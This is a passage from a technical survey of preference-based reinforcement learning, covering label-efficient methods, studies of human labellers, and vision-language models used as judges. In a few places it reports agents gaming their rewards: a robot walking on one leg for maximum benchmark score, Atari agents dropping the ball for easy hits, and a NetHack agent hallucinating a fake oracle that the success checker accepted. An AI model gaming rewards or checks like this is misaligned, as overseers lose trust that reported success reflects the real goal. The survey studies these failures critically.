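Their two-legged robot shows why human feedback can be useful even when a programmed reward already exists. When trained on the benchmark's own reward, the robot earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, but it learned to walk on both from 200 human labels. This evidence has the same limits as the evidence from the 2017 backflip.

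### Pseudo-labels and cropped clips

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, added two ways of getting more training data from the same labels.

The first is *pseudo-labelling*. The program takes pairs from the replay buffer that nobody has judged and uses the reward model to predict which clip a person would prefer. It treats the prediction as a label only if the model gives one clip a probability above 0.99 of being preferred. In the Bradley-Terry model, this threshold requires a lead of about 4.6 in total reward, and the 0.999 threshold used on some tasks requires a lead of about 6.9.

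The second is *cropping*. The program cuts both clips in a pair to the same random length, choosing a separate starting point in each, and keeps the original label. One label then yields many slightly different training examples. Cropping can make the label wrong if a single moment decided the comparison. For example, if a clip lost because a neat fold fell apart at the very end, a crop that leaves out the ending should no longer lose.

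SURF combines pseudo-labeling with cropping. It predicts each pseudo-label from the full clips, then trains the reward model to predict the same label from the cropped clips, which show less of the behavior.

On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF with 400 labels matched SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE fell far short with the same number. Park and colleagues note that PEBBLE's original experiment used 2,500 labels for this task, about six times as many, though that experiment didn't test how few labels would be enough.

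In an ablation on two-legged walking with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and using both worked best. SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with 50 or 100 labels. SURF also worked from camera images, where training with 200 labels came close to training with the true reward on the same task.

All of these labels came from a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. If people gave the labels, SURF could copy a mistake into many pseudo-labels, because the threshold only tests the reward model's confidence, which can be high even when its prediction is wrong.

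### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE's exploration phase ends before the first question. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring afterwards. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus wherever the reward models disagree:

total reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

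If three reward models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for an action, their average is 0.5 and standard deviation is 0.245. With β at its starting value of 0.05, the bonus is only 0.012. β then shrinks during training, so the agent increasingly follows the average prediction.

Disagreement sampling, described in the previous section, can only choose among existing clips. RUNE encourages the agent to produce new behaviour that the labels don't yet cover, so the teacher can judge it.

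Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE and tested it with the full number of labels and with half as many. The table shows success rates over five runs.

| Task | Full number of labels | PEBBLE, all labels | PEBBLE, half | PEBBLE with RUNE, half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 64% | 80% |
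| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Close a door | 1,000 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 1,000 | 94% | 86% | 99% |

RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them on every task. But PEBBLE also lost little on some tasks when its labels were halved, and a single run can account for much of the difference between two results. For example, PEBBLE's 80% success rate at closing a door has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

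Another way to encourage exploration is to train a *dynamics model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It needs no labels, because the agent's own experience shows what happened next. Liang and colleagues tested two bonuses based on such models. One rewarded the agent when a model's prediction was wrong, and the other when several models disagreed. Both helped PEBBLE learn with less practice, but RUNE learned faster on all the tasks in the comparison. A likely reason is that unfamiliar behaviour isn't always worth asking about. How a cloth crumples on the floor is hard to predict, but the labels may already make clear that dropping it is bad.

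### Pretraining the reward model on related tasks

PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE start each task with an untrained reward model. Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot method first trains the model on other tasks, so it needs only small changes for a new one.

They use model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that adapt quickly. Let ψ be the reward model's weights and L the cross-entropy loss. For each earlier task, the program takes a trial step towards fitting that task's comparisons:

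ψ′ = ψ − α∇L(ψ)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program then measures the loss at ψ′ and adjusts the original ψ to reduce it. Repeating this over many tasks produces weights that need only a few steps to fit a similar task, though they don't fit any one task especially well. Whenever new labels arrive, the program returns to these starting weights and adapts them again using all the labels for the new task.

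Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on six robot-arm tasks that were not part of the pretraining, using a twentieth of the maximum number of labels PEBBLE had received in its original experiments. Their agents did as well as SAC with the true reward on every task except pressing a button, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. Pretraining the reward model and then updating it in the ordinary way worked less well, so repeatedly returning to the starting weights helps.

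The pretraining used 1.5 million comparisons, far more than it saved, with 6,000 for each of 25 variations of 10 tasks. A program answered them all from known rewards, so people didn't have to, but somebody had to write those rewards first. The approach therefore makes most sense for a robot that will learn many similar tasks. Hejna and Sadigh expect that starting from scratch would work better for a task very different from those used in pretraining.

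They also moved policies from simulation to a physical Franka arm. When the arm had to reach an unseen target, it stopped about 6 cm away on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. This is a clear improvement, but they counted an attempt as successful only if the arm came within 2.5 cm of the target.

### Ranked lists instead of separate pairs

A program can get more training data from comparisons by arranging the clips in a ranked list. To place a new clip, the person compares it with the clip in the middle of the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on. Ranking 100 clips this way takes at most 573 comparisons and gives an order for all 4,950 pairs. That is nearly nine pairs per comparison, instead of the one pair that each separate comparison would give. Choi and colleagues' Listwise Reward Estimation also learns from ranked lists.

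The implied pairs are less informative than nine independent answers. Each answer still gives at most one bit of information, and a mistake early in the search can put a clip in the wrong half of the list and mislabel dozens of pairs. The questions also tend to get harder as the search narrows, because the remaining clips are closer in quality.

### Learning from comparisons without a reward model

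An ordinary preference-learning agent may train up to four networks: a reward model, one or two value networks and a policy. Errors in the reward model carry over into the value estimates and then into the policy. In 2023, two methods removed the reward model.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, observed that a value network already implies a reward. Let Q(s, a) be the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s, and V the value of a state. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

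implied reward = Q(s, a) − γV(next state)

Inverse preference learning (IPL) adds up these implied rewards over each clip, puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains Q directly on the answers. Its loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average (implied reward)²

The second term is a penalty. Without it, Q can keep growing, because comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every reward. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward can raise Q by up to 100. When the researchers removed the penalty, the score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 74 to 10.

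They tested IPL on the human labels that Kim and colleagues collected for Preference Transformer. The table averages scores over eight datasets, with five runs each for IPL and the retuned reward model.

| Method | Average score | Average standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| True reward | 81 | 11 |
| Ordinary reward model, as Kim and colleagues ran it | 68 | 10 |
| Ordinary reward model, retuned and with cropped clips | 84 | 8 |
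| Preference Transformer | 79 | 9 |
| IPL | 79 | 5 |

IPL matched Preference Transformer with less than a tenth of the parameters, and its results varied less between runs. But the ordinary reward model did best after Hejna and Sadigh tuned it carefully and added cropping. Most of its lead over IPL comes from one dataset, so its 16-point gain over the earlier version of the same model matters more. Part of the advantage reported for newer designs may come from weak tuning of the method they replace.

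IPL did not consistently save labels either. With 500 scripted comparisons, it pressed a button in 53% of attempts, compared with 66% for the ordinary reward model. With 4,000, the rates were 90% for IPL and 78% for the reward model. On a sweeping task with 4,000 labels, IPL did slightly worse. Its main benefit is having fewer networks and settings to tune. But its implied reward and policy both change throughout training, which sometimes made learning less stable.

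Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, went further and removed the value network too. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, so a clip's score is the sum of its optimal advantages. If the agent's goal includes a bonus for varied actions, as in SAC, the optimal advantage of an action has a simple relation to the best policy:

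advantage = α × log(probability of the action under the best policy)

Here α is the size of the bonus. A policy network already outputs these probabilities, so it can score clips by itself:

S(clip) = α × sum of γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

loss = −log [exp(S(preferred)) / (exp(S(preferred)) + exp(S(rejected)))]

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the policy's log-probabilities in place of predicted rewards. With α = 1 and no discounting, exp(S) is the product of the action probabilities in a clip. If the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected clip 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.20 and 0.05. The predicted probability of the person's answer is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. Training raises this probability by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

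CPL also removes the ambiguity about the constant. The probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1, so the network can't raise every advantage by the same amount. The loss extends to ranked lists by contrasting each clip with all those ranked below it.

Hejna and colleagues trained a policy to imitate recorded robot-arm behaviour from camera images, then used CPL to improve it with comparisons. CPL matched earlier reinforcement learning methods while running 1.6 times faster and using a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per recording, it beat them on five of six tasks.

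### When no new labels can be collected

Direct methods suit offline learning because they can train on a fixed set of comparisons without any practice. But CPL's loss covers only the actions in the compared clips. In the example above, halving all four probabilities gives products of 0.05 and 0.0125. The predicted answer of 0.8 and the loss stay the same, but the policy now puts more probability on actions in neither clip. CPL provably finds the best policy if people judge by regret and comparisons are unlimited, but many policies fit a limited set equally well, and some of them choose actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues therefore also describe versions with an extra term that keeps the policy closer to the recorded behaviour.

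An online method could show people the resulting mistakes and ask about them. In offline learning, nobody judges the new behaviour, which also limits methods that use a reward model. But a reward model can score recordings that people never compared, or guide further practice in a simulator. CPL produces no separate reward that could do either. IPL falls between CPL and reward-model methods, because it can train its value function on unlabelled recordings, and Hejna and Sadigh also combined it with PEBBLE for online learning.

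### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on CPL for offline tasks where the policy must also be safe. PrefMoE, PrefO2O and Heo and colleagues' PoLiCER, all from 2026, keep a separate reward model.

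## How real people label: speed, errors and disagreement

Most methods in the previous section used a scripted teacher. Real people take a few seconds over each answer, make mistakes, and sometimes reward things the benchmark doesn't score.

The people who label in these experiments are often the researchers themselves. They labelled the 2017 backflips, PEBBLE's new behaviours and all the comparisons for Preference Transformer. Hu and colleagues tested QPA with answers from only two people. Yuan and colleagues point out that the earlier benchmarks for learning from comparisons all used scripted teachers. Relatively few experiments have used outsiders who knew nothing about the method.

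### How fast people answer

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two clips of one to two seconds each. They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". At that pace, 700 labels take between 35 minutes and an hour, and the 5,500 labels for an Atari game take between 4.6 and 7.6 hours. The longest job took about five hours, so those contractors must have worked near the fast end of the range. When Ibarz and colleagues estimated human time a year later, they assumed 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each.

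These speeds depend on short clips and simple instructions. The 2017 contractors had to judge only what happened within a clip, not what led up to it. If a clip began after the agent had died, they could treat it as average play.

Yuan and colleagues showed crowd workers four-second clips of running robots. Labeling 2,000 pairs would take a worker over two hours, even if both clips played side by side and the worker answered as soon as they ended. Yuan and colleagues don't report how long the workers took to answer.

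### Human labels against scripted ones

On most of the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that 700 human labels did about as well as 350 to 700 scripted ones.

The four-legged robot was an exception, because human labels worked significantly better there. Much of the improvement came from the instructions, which told contractors to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright. This preference turned out to help the robot learn to run. The benchmark's own reward also has a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

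On most Atari games, human labels did as well as scripted ones or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human labels matched about 3,300 scripted ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have made mistakes, disagreed with one another when labelling the same run, or worked at uneven rates. If a contractor answers hundreds of questions in one sitting, most cover similar behaviour because the agent has had little time to change.

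The clearest success in Atari was Enduro, where, as described earlier, contractors rewarded progress towards overtaking.

Ibarz and colleagues got less encouraging results when contractors labelled clips from agents that had started with demonstrations. Human labels beat scripted ones only in Beamrider, did about as well in most games, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong, a few scripted labels were enough, but agents trained on human labels improved a lot when they got more. As in 2017, each human result comes from a single run.

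To find out what had gone wrong, Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the game's score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In Enduro, the two agreed well. In Qbert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, the reward learned from people over 25 steps was about the same whether the player changed one tile or two. This mattered little, because the reward still followed the score over 1,000 steps.

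In the three games where human labels did clearly worse, the learned reward didn't match the score. The labellers seem to have wanted something different:

- In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the score does not, and the agent became passive.
- In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. It could then pay the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

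The Breakout labellers may have been following instructions. The 2017 guide to the game first lists hitting the ball with the paddle, then breaking blocks.

### When rewarding progress helps

In the games that are hard to explore, a person could in principle help by rewarding promising moves before the agent has scored any points. Ibarz and colleagues found that their labellers preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. But these labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore.

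One likely explanation is that the value of exploring depends on what the agent has already done. Walking towards a room is useful the first time, but the reward model's input is only the last four screens, so it rewards the hundredth visit as much as the first.

Rewarding the agent for hitting the ball in Pong has a similar problem, because it can hit the ball repeatedly without winning a point. In Enduro, an agent that keeps catching up with the car in front will soon overtake it, so the partial reward leads to the real one. For the four-legged robot, the instructions made speed the deciding factor whenever both clips showed it upright, so once it had learned to stand, labelers were comparing how fast it ran.

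Rewarding progress therefore seems to help when the agent can't keep collecting the reward without getting closer to the goal. Potential shaping guarantees this by taking back the reward when the agent loses its progress. A person who judges short clips one pair at a time can't easily check whether her answers produce such a reward.

### A hundred crowd workers

Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked in reinforcement learning or robotics. Each received a description of the task, rules for judging it and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For most tasks, the workers compared 2,000 pairs. The researchers mixed in pairs they had labelled themselves, and discarded workers' labels when their accuracy on those pairs fell below a set level.

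They tested this procedure on a simulated left turn at a junction. Five workers in each condition labelled 100 trajectories. The examples and the filter each improved accuracy significantly, and with both, the workers agreed with the researchers 98% of the time.

That figure is probably close to the best that crowd workers can do, because the filter removes labels for disagreeing with the researchers and the rules left little to interpret. A car that reached the finish beat one that didn't, a crash counted against a car, and otherwise the faster car won.

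The table compares offline agents trained on the workers' labels, on scripted labels and on the true reward. All of them use implicit Q-learning, the most consistent of the three offline algorithms in the study. The first three rows use an ordinary reward model that rates each step separately, and give scores on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The last row gives the percentage of successful drives.

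| Tasks | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running robots (9 datasets) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand (9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving (3) | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Agents trained on crowd labels and scripted labels did about equally well on the running and maze tasks. On the robot hand tasks, almost all of the gap between the two comes from one hammering dataset, where results with crowd labels varied enormously between runs. But the running datasets come from D4RL, where agents can do well even with an uninformative reward, so similar scores there are weak evidence that the labels were equally good.

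The choice of algorithm also affects how crowd labels compare with scripted ones. With TD3+BC, which combines reinforcement learning with copying the recorded actions, crowd labels on the running tasks scored 51.9 and scripted ones 74.8. With a transformer in place of the ordinary reward model, crowd labels scored 71.8 and scripted ones 63.3.

The driving results are better evidence that people can improve on a programmed reward. On the left turn, agents trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents trained on the hand-written reward. In one example, the agent trained on crowd labels waited behind a stopped car, while the other agent drove into it. The workers' rules put arriving safely ahead of speed, whereas the hand-written reward trades the two off by combining eight terms, including 20 points for reaching the goal and a 40-point penalty for a collision.

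Yuan and colleagues also report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones in five Atari games, but with three runs per game, the difference exceeds the variation between runs only in Breakout and Qbert. In Breakout, agents scored 33.5 points with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, whereas Ibarz and colleagues got poor results with human labels. Yuan and colleagues had workers play the game for at least ten minutes before labeling, and told them that the clip with the higher score was better. Their agents also learned from recordings, so they had less opportunity to discover tricks such as dropping the ball.

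### Mistakes and disagreement

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that 5% to 10% of the human labels in their experiments were wrong. When they gave a scripted teacher similar error rates, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Lee and colleagues found more widespread harm when their simulated teacher reversed 10% of its answers, although they used different tasks and algorithms. An error rate that is safe for one task may therefore be too high for another.

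A mistake is different from a disagreement. A labeller who presses the wrong key would change her answer on a second look. But if one person wants a neat fold and another wants a quick one, both can answer without error and still contradict each other. Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer the neat fold and 30% the quick one. The reward model will score the neat fold about 0.85 higher, because that gap makes the predicted probability of choosing it 0.7. It would learn the same gap from one person who slightly preferred neat folds and chose them 70% of the time.

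Asking several people about the same pair, and asking each of them twice, would separate the two cases. Christiano et al., Ibarz et al. and Yuan et al. do not report how often two labellers agreed on the same pair. The 98% in the driving test is agreement between workers and the researchers, not among workers.

People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. The labellers who penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge may have done something similar.

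### Filtering out wrong labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added a filter for wrong labels to PEBBLE. The filter relies on wrong labels tending to have a high loss early in training, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

If the reward model gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.9, it gives every reversed label at most 0.1, so the loss on a reversed label is at least −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. More generally, if the loss on correct labels never exceeds a small number ρ, the loss on a reversed label is at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2.

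The program doesn't know which labels are correct, so it sets ρ to the highest loss among the labels it trusted at the last update. Its threshold is

threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + βs

Here α is a setting of at most 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. The last term allows for unfamiliar behaviour, which can raise the loss on correct labels too. β shrinks as training goes on. The program trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold. If a label's loss exceeds a second, fixed threshold, the program reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. It leaves out labels whose loss falls between the two thresholds.

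An untrained reward model would be bad at identifying which labels to trust, so RIME first trains it to predict the exploration reward from PEBBLE's opening phase. The agent can then also keep the value network from that phase, whereas PEBBLE resets it. In tests on two walking tasks with 30% of the labels wrong, this reduced the drop in performance when preference learning began and sped up the recovery.

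Cheng and colleagues report that RIME significantly outperforms earlier methods when labels are noisy, and that it suits non-expert labellers better. But their main experiments use a scripted teacher that reverses answers at random. RIME's filter can only detect labels that conflict with the pattern in the other labels. If a person always values hitting the ball over scoring, the reward model learns this preference and the filter accepts her labels as correct. If a minority of labellers want something different from the rest, RIME may reverse their honest answers.

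An alternative is to model the differences between people directly. Cheng and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments used.

### Training the labellers

Researchers can also influence how people judge, as in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues described earlier. The table shows whether each change brought people's answers significantly closer to the intended model (summed reward or regret) in grid games where actions have predictable results.

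| Change | People per group | Closer to summed reward | Closer to regret |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Show each clip's exact total or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people on the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people on one game, test on another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

Only the regret training failed to carry over to the new game. Tiredness may be part of the reason, because participants who received it reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, since untrained people's labels in the new game already fitted the regret model better than trained people's labels fitted the summed-reward model.

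The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers also asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage people to judge by summed reward, and which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to judge by regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, they tried asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each clip ended, but the only significant effect was to move answers towards regret. With nine or ten people per group, these experiments could easily miss modest effects.

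Answers that fit a preference model better don't always produce a better reward function. Training people to judge by summed reward made their answers fit that model better, but the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguities that summed-reward comparisons leave in the reward. They write in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards, but they mark this case as worse in their summary of results.

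### Comparisons or ratings?

Christiano and colleagues' main argument for comparisons is that people find it harder to give consistent scores. Yuan and colleagues write that ratings can be less demanding than comparisons, but neither group gives measurements to support its claim.

In theory, ratings use a person's time more efficiently than comparisons. Rating a clip "good", "average" or "bad" gives up to 1.58 bits of information, the same as a comparison that allows ties, but the person watches only one clip instead of two. Rating-based reinforcement learning divides the range of possible total rewards for a clip into bands, one for each rating, and trains the reward model to put each clip in the band the person chose. This works only if the person's standards don't change as the agent improves.

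Other forms of feedback require more detail. Yuan and colleagues had workers compare 4,000 pairs of clips of a walking robot on five attributes: speed, stride, preferred leg, torso height and how human the movement looked. A single agent could then adjust its behaviour to match a requested mix of these attributes. In a small blind test, five people watched three videos of the robot with different settings for human-like movement. All five correctly picked the most human-like video, and four correctly picked the least human-like.

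In another experiment, workers marked the important moments in recordings of an agent moving through a maze. A network learned to predict these moments, and the agent used the predictions as intermediate goals. Average scores rose from 60 to 132 in a medium maze and from 97 to 151 in a large one, though they varied widely across the three runs. Yuan and colleagues didn't time the marking, so it is unclear whether an hour of it helps an agent more than an hour of comparisons.

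## Replacing some human labels with machine judgements

PEBBLE took about 25,000 labels to learn to open a drawer. A person would need 33 hours to provide them at the pace Ibarz and colleagues assumed. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and can answer questions about them, so it can compare an agent's behaviour in a person's place. The reward model then learns from these answers as it would from a person's.

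### Comparing two images

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, added an automatic judge of this kind to PEBBLE. A person describes the goal in a sentence, such as "to straighten the blue rope", and doesn't label anything. The program then picks two random camera images from the agent's experience and queries the model in two stages:

1. The model describes each image and any difference in how well the two achieve the goal.
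2. The program sends this description back and asks for one number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no difference or the description is unsure.

The program discards pairs marked −1. Each clip is a single image, so the Bradley-Terry formula compares two predicted rewards instead of two totals. A single image can show how well the arm has folded a cloth, but not whether the arm moved smoothly. Asking for the description first raised success on three of the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested it.

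The method used up to 20,000 queries on each of seven simulated tasks. On six of them, its agents did at least as well as those trained on a scripted teacher's labels. The exception was folding a cloth. Google's Gemini Pro judged the other tasks but did poorly on this one, so Wang and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V, whose usage limits restricted them to 500 queries.

Comparisons also worked better than asking the same model to score each image from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero even as the drawer opened, probably because the model had scored most training images 0.

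When the arm had to sweep a cube into a hole, the machine's labels even worked better than the scripted teacher's. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark's reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. However, they described the goal as "minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", so a person had still chosen the measure of progress.

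### Comparing messages in NetHack

A text-only language model can judge play in a game that describes events in words. NetHack, a dungeon game, shows a short message such as "The door opens." on 10% to 20% of its screens. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the language model Llama 2 to compare pairs of these messages from recorded play. The model summarised what it knew about the game and analysed the messages, then chose one or neither, with "neither" counted as a tie. The reward model learned from these answers before the agent started training and did not change afterwards.

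The program ignored predicted rewards below a threshold and reduced the rest each time a message reappeared in the same game, so opening a hundredth door earned less than opening the first. This avoided a problem that Ibarz and colleagues had in Atari, where the reward for exploring didn't fall with repetition.

Agents trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that rewarding events that usually come before progress, such as opening a door, makes it easier to work out which actions deserve credit.

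Changing the prompt changes what the agent learns. Adding a preference for agents that maximise their gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, while adding a preference for going down the dungeon led to only 17% more descents.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect what the agent learns. One task was to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. With one prompt, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic corpse so that a nearby monster would look like the oracle, and the program checking for success accepted this. With a reworded prompt that had nearly the same meaning, it learned to go down and find the real oracle. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) concerns the same weakness in robot reward models, which can give one trajectory contradictory rewards for paraphrases of the same instruction.

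### How often machine judges are right

Wang and colleagues found more correct labels than incorrect ones on all seven of their tasks. Accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images.

*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in more detail, using pairs of frames that were different numbers of frames apart in a demonstration of each task. The table shows the accuracy of the answers and, in brackets, the share of pairs that got no answer. Both are averages over five vision-language models, using a prompt that encouraged caution.

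| Frames apart | Open drawer | Close door | Push ball into goal | Press button |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–5 | 61% (61%) | 75% (89%) | 54% (77%) | 56% (77%) |
| 6–10 | 80% (62%) | 100% (88%) | 91% (65%) | 69% (68%) |
| 11–20 | 91% (49%) | 100% (82%) | 100% (73%) | 97% (66%) |
| 21–30 | 100% (30%) | 100% (61%) | – | 98% (55%) |
| 31 or more | 99% (12%) | – | – | 100% (45%) |

When the frames were very close together, the models left most pairs unanswered, and their answers on two tasks were little better than guesses. Overall accuracy was 92.3%, and the error rate of about 8% is within the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues estimated for their human labels. But this comparison favors the models, because frames from one demonstration mostly show steady progress, while an agent in training fails in many different ways.

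Several kinds of error recur:

- *Order.* With the prompt from RL-VLM-F, Wu and colleagues found that models often favoured whichever image came second. Models also attributed details of one image to the other. Having the model analyse each image separately before comparing them greatly reduced both problems. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to rank finished robot policies, puts the two videos in random order.
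- *Wrong object.* *TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives the example of a robot told to put an onion in a pot. It left the onion on the table and moved an egg to the pot instead. The correct score was 1 out of 5, but four other models gave it 4 or 5.
- *Small details and contact.* Whether a gripper is slightly open or closed can decide whether a grasp succeeds, but it changes only a small part of the image.
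- *Camera view.* In the Meta-World tasks, Wang and colleagues moved the camera so that the object was clearly visible near the centre, and made the robot transparent so that it wouldn't distract the model. They don't report how accurate the labels were without these changes. A physical robot would need image editing to remove it from the picture.

### Asking only questions the model can answer

An unanswered query costs as much computing time as an answered one. SPEAR therefore trains a small network to predict whether the vision-language model will answer, much as DAPPER predicts whether a person can tell two policies apart. The network compares the two images as a whole and patch by patch, and keeps learning from the model's responses during training. Each pair's score is

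score = probability of an answer × information gain

A pair that would give 0.35 bits of information, with a 30% chance of an answer, scores 0.105. A pair that would give only 0.20 bits, with a 90% chance, scores 0.18, so the program ranks it higher. The program then picks a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs to avoid asking nearly the same question many times.

On the drawer task, SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach a 30% success rate, and RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. However, 29.6% of SPEAR's queries and 55.5% of RL-VLM-F's produced no answer, so both methods used about 700 usable answers. SPEAR needed fewer queries almost entirely because it wasted fewer. Total training time was 9.1 hours with SPEAR, compared with 13.6 hours with RL-VLM-F.

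SPEAR also addresses the problem that an untrained agent's attempts all look equally bad. The vision-language model first writes a rough reward program based on measurable distances, such as the gap between the gripper and the handle. Once the agent stops improving on this reward, it switches to the reward learned from comparisons, and it sometimes takes random actions to keep its behaviour varied.

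Using the same vision-language model as judge, SPEAR averaged 88.9% success across six simulated tasks and RL-VLM-F averaged 65.1%. Much of this lead probably comes from better exploration, because removing both exploration measures cut success from 88% to 25% in an ablation with a simulated judge. Accurate labels alone were not enough, since PEBBLE averaged only 51% on the six tasks with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes.

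### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

Large vision-language models are slow, taking about five seconds per query in one set of experiments, which is no faster than a person. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, get most of their labels from a much smaller model that takes under 0.009 seconds. Their method, ROVED, starts with 250 labels from a better judge and then repeats four steps:

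1. *Cheap labels.* The program draws 128 pairs of 50-step clips. The small model converts each image and the written goal into vectors and measures how closely they match. The clip with the higher total wins.
2. *Filtering.* The program runs the cheap labels through RIME's filter, which uses the reward model's losses to accept some and reverse others. RIME leaves out the uncertain ones, but ROVED keeps them for the next step.
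3. *Better labels.* The program sends up to 32 of the uncertain pairs to the better judge.
4. *Training.* The reward model learns from both kinds of label. The better judge's answers also train two small layers added to the cheap model, whose original weights stay fixed. These layers also learn to predict the robot's action from the images before and after it, which helps the cheap model cope as the robot's behaviour changes.

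The small model was not good enough to judge alone. Agents trained only on its rewards achieved no meaningful success. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, found that filtering the labels did not solve the problem, because the reward model used as the filter had learned from the same bad labels and amplified their errors. When the small model was not fine-tuned, success rose at first and later fell.

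The project page for *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* lists how many labels from the better judge each method needed for similar performance:

| Task | PEBBLE | ROVED | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Close a door | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Close a window | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Press a button | 4,000 | 1,500 | 63% |
| Open a drawer | 25,000 | 5,000 | 80% |

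The claimed reduction in labels of up to 90% comes from reusing a lightweight model that had already adapted to another task. After learning to open a door, ROVED needed 2,500 labels for the drawer task, a tenth of PEBBLE's 25,000. The 2,500 seems to leave out the labels used for the door.

Ghosh and colleagues write that the better judge can be a person or a large vision-language model, but they don't identify the judge used in their main experiments. The 2025 version calls the labels "human feedback" but doesn't describe any labellers. The judge was almost certainly a scripted teacher, because labelling five PEBBLE runs with 25,000 labels each would have taken people about 170 hours for the drawer task alone.

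This matters because the filter picks out pairs that are hard to judge. A scripted teacher can answer them perfectly, but many of them might be as hard for a person as they were for the machine. In separate runs, Ghosh and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the better judge, and ROVED matched RL-VLM-F with half as many Gemini queries. This shows that the method can work with an imperfect judge, but not how much of a person's time it would save.

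### Reward models for many robots

RL-VLM-F, SPEAR and ROVED train a new reward model for each task. A general-purpose model such as Robometer can instead score a robot's video directly from a written instruction. Its training data contain over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The researchers constructed the comparisons automatically in three ways:

- They paired a successful attempt with a failed or less complete one at the same task.
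- They paired videos of different tasks and preferred the one that matched the instruction.
- They played part of a successful video backwards and preferred the original, which teaches the model that undoing progress is bad.

The model always receives eight frames per video, so it can't use a video's length as a clue to its quality.

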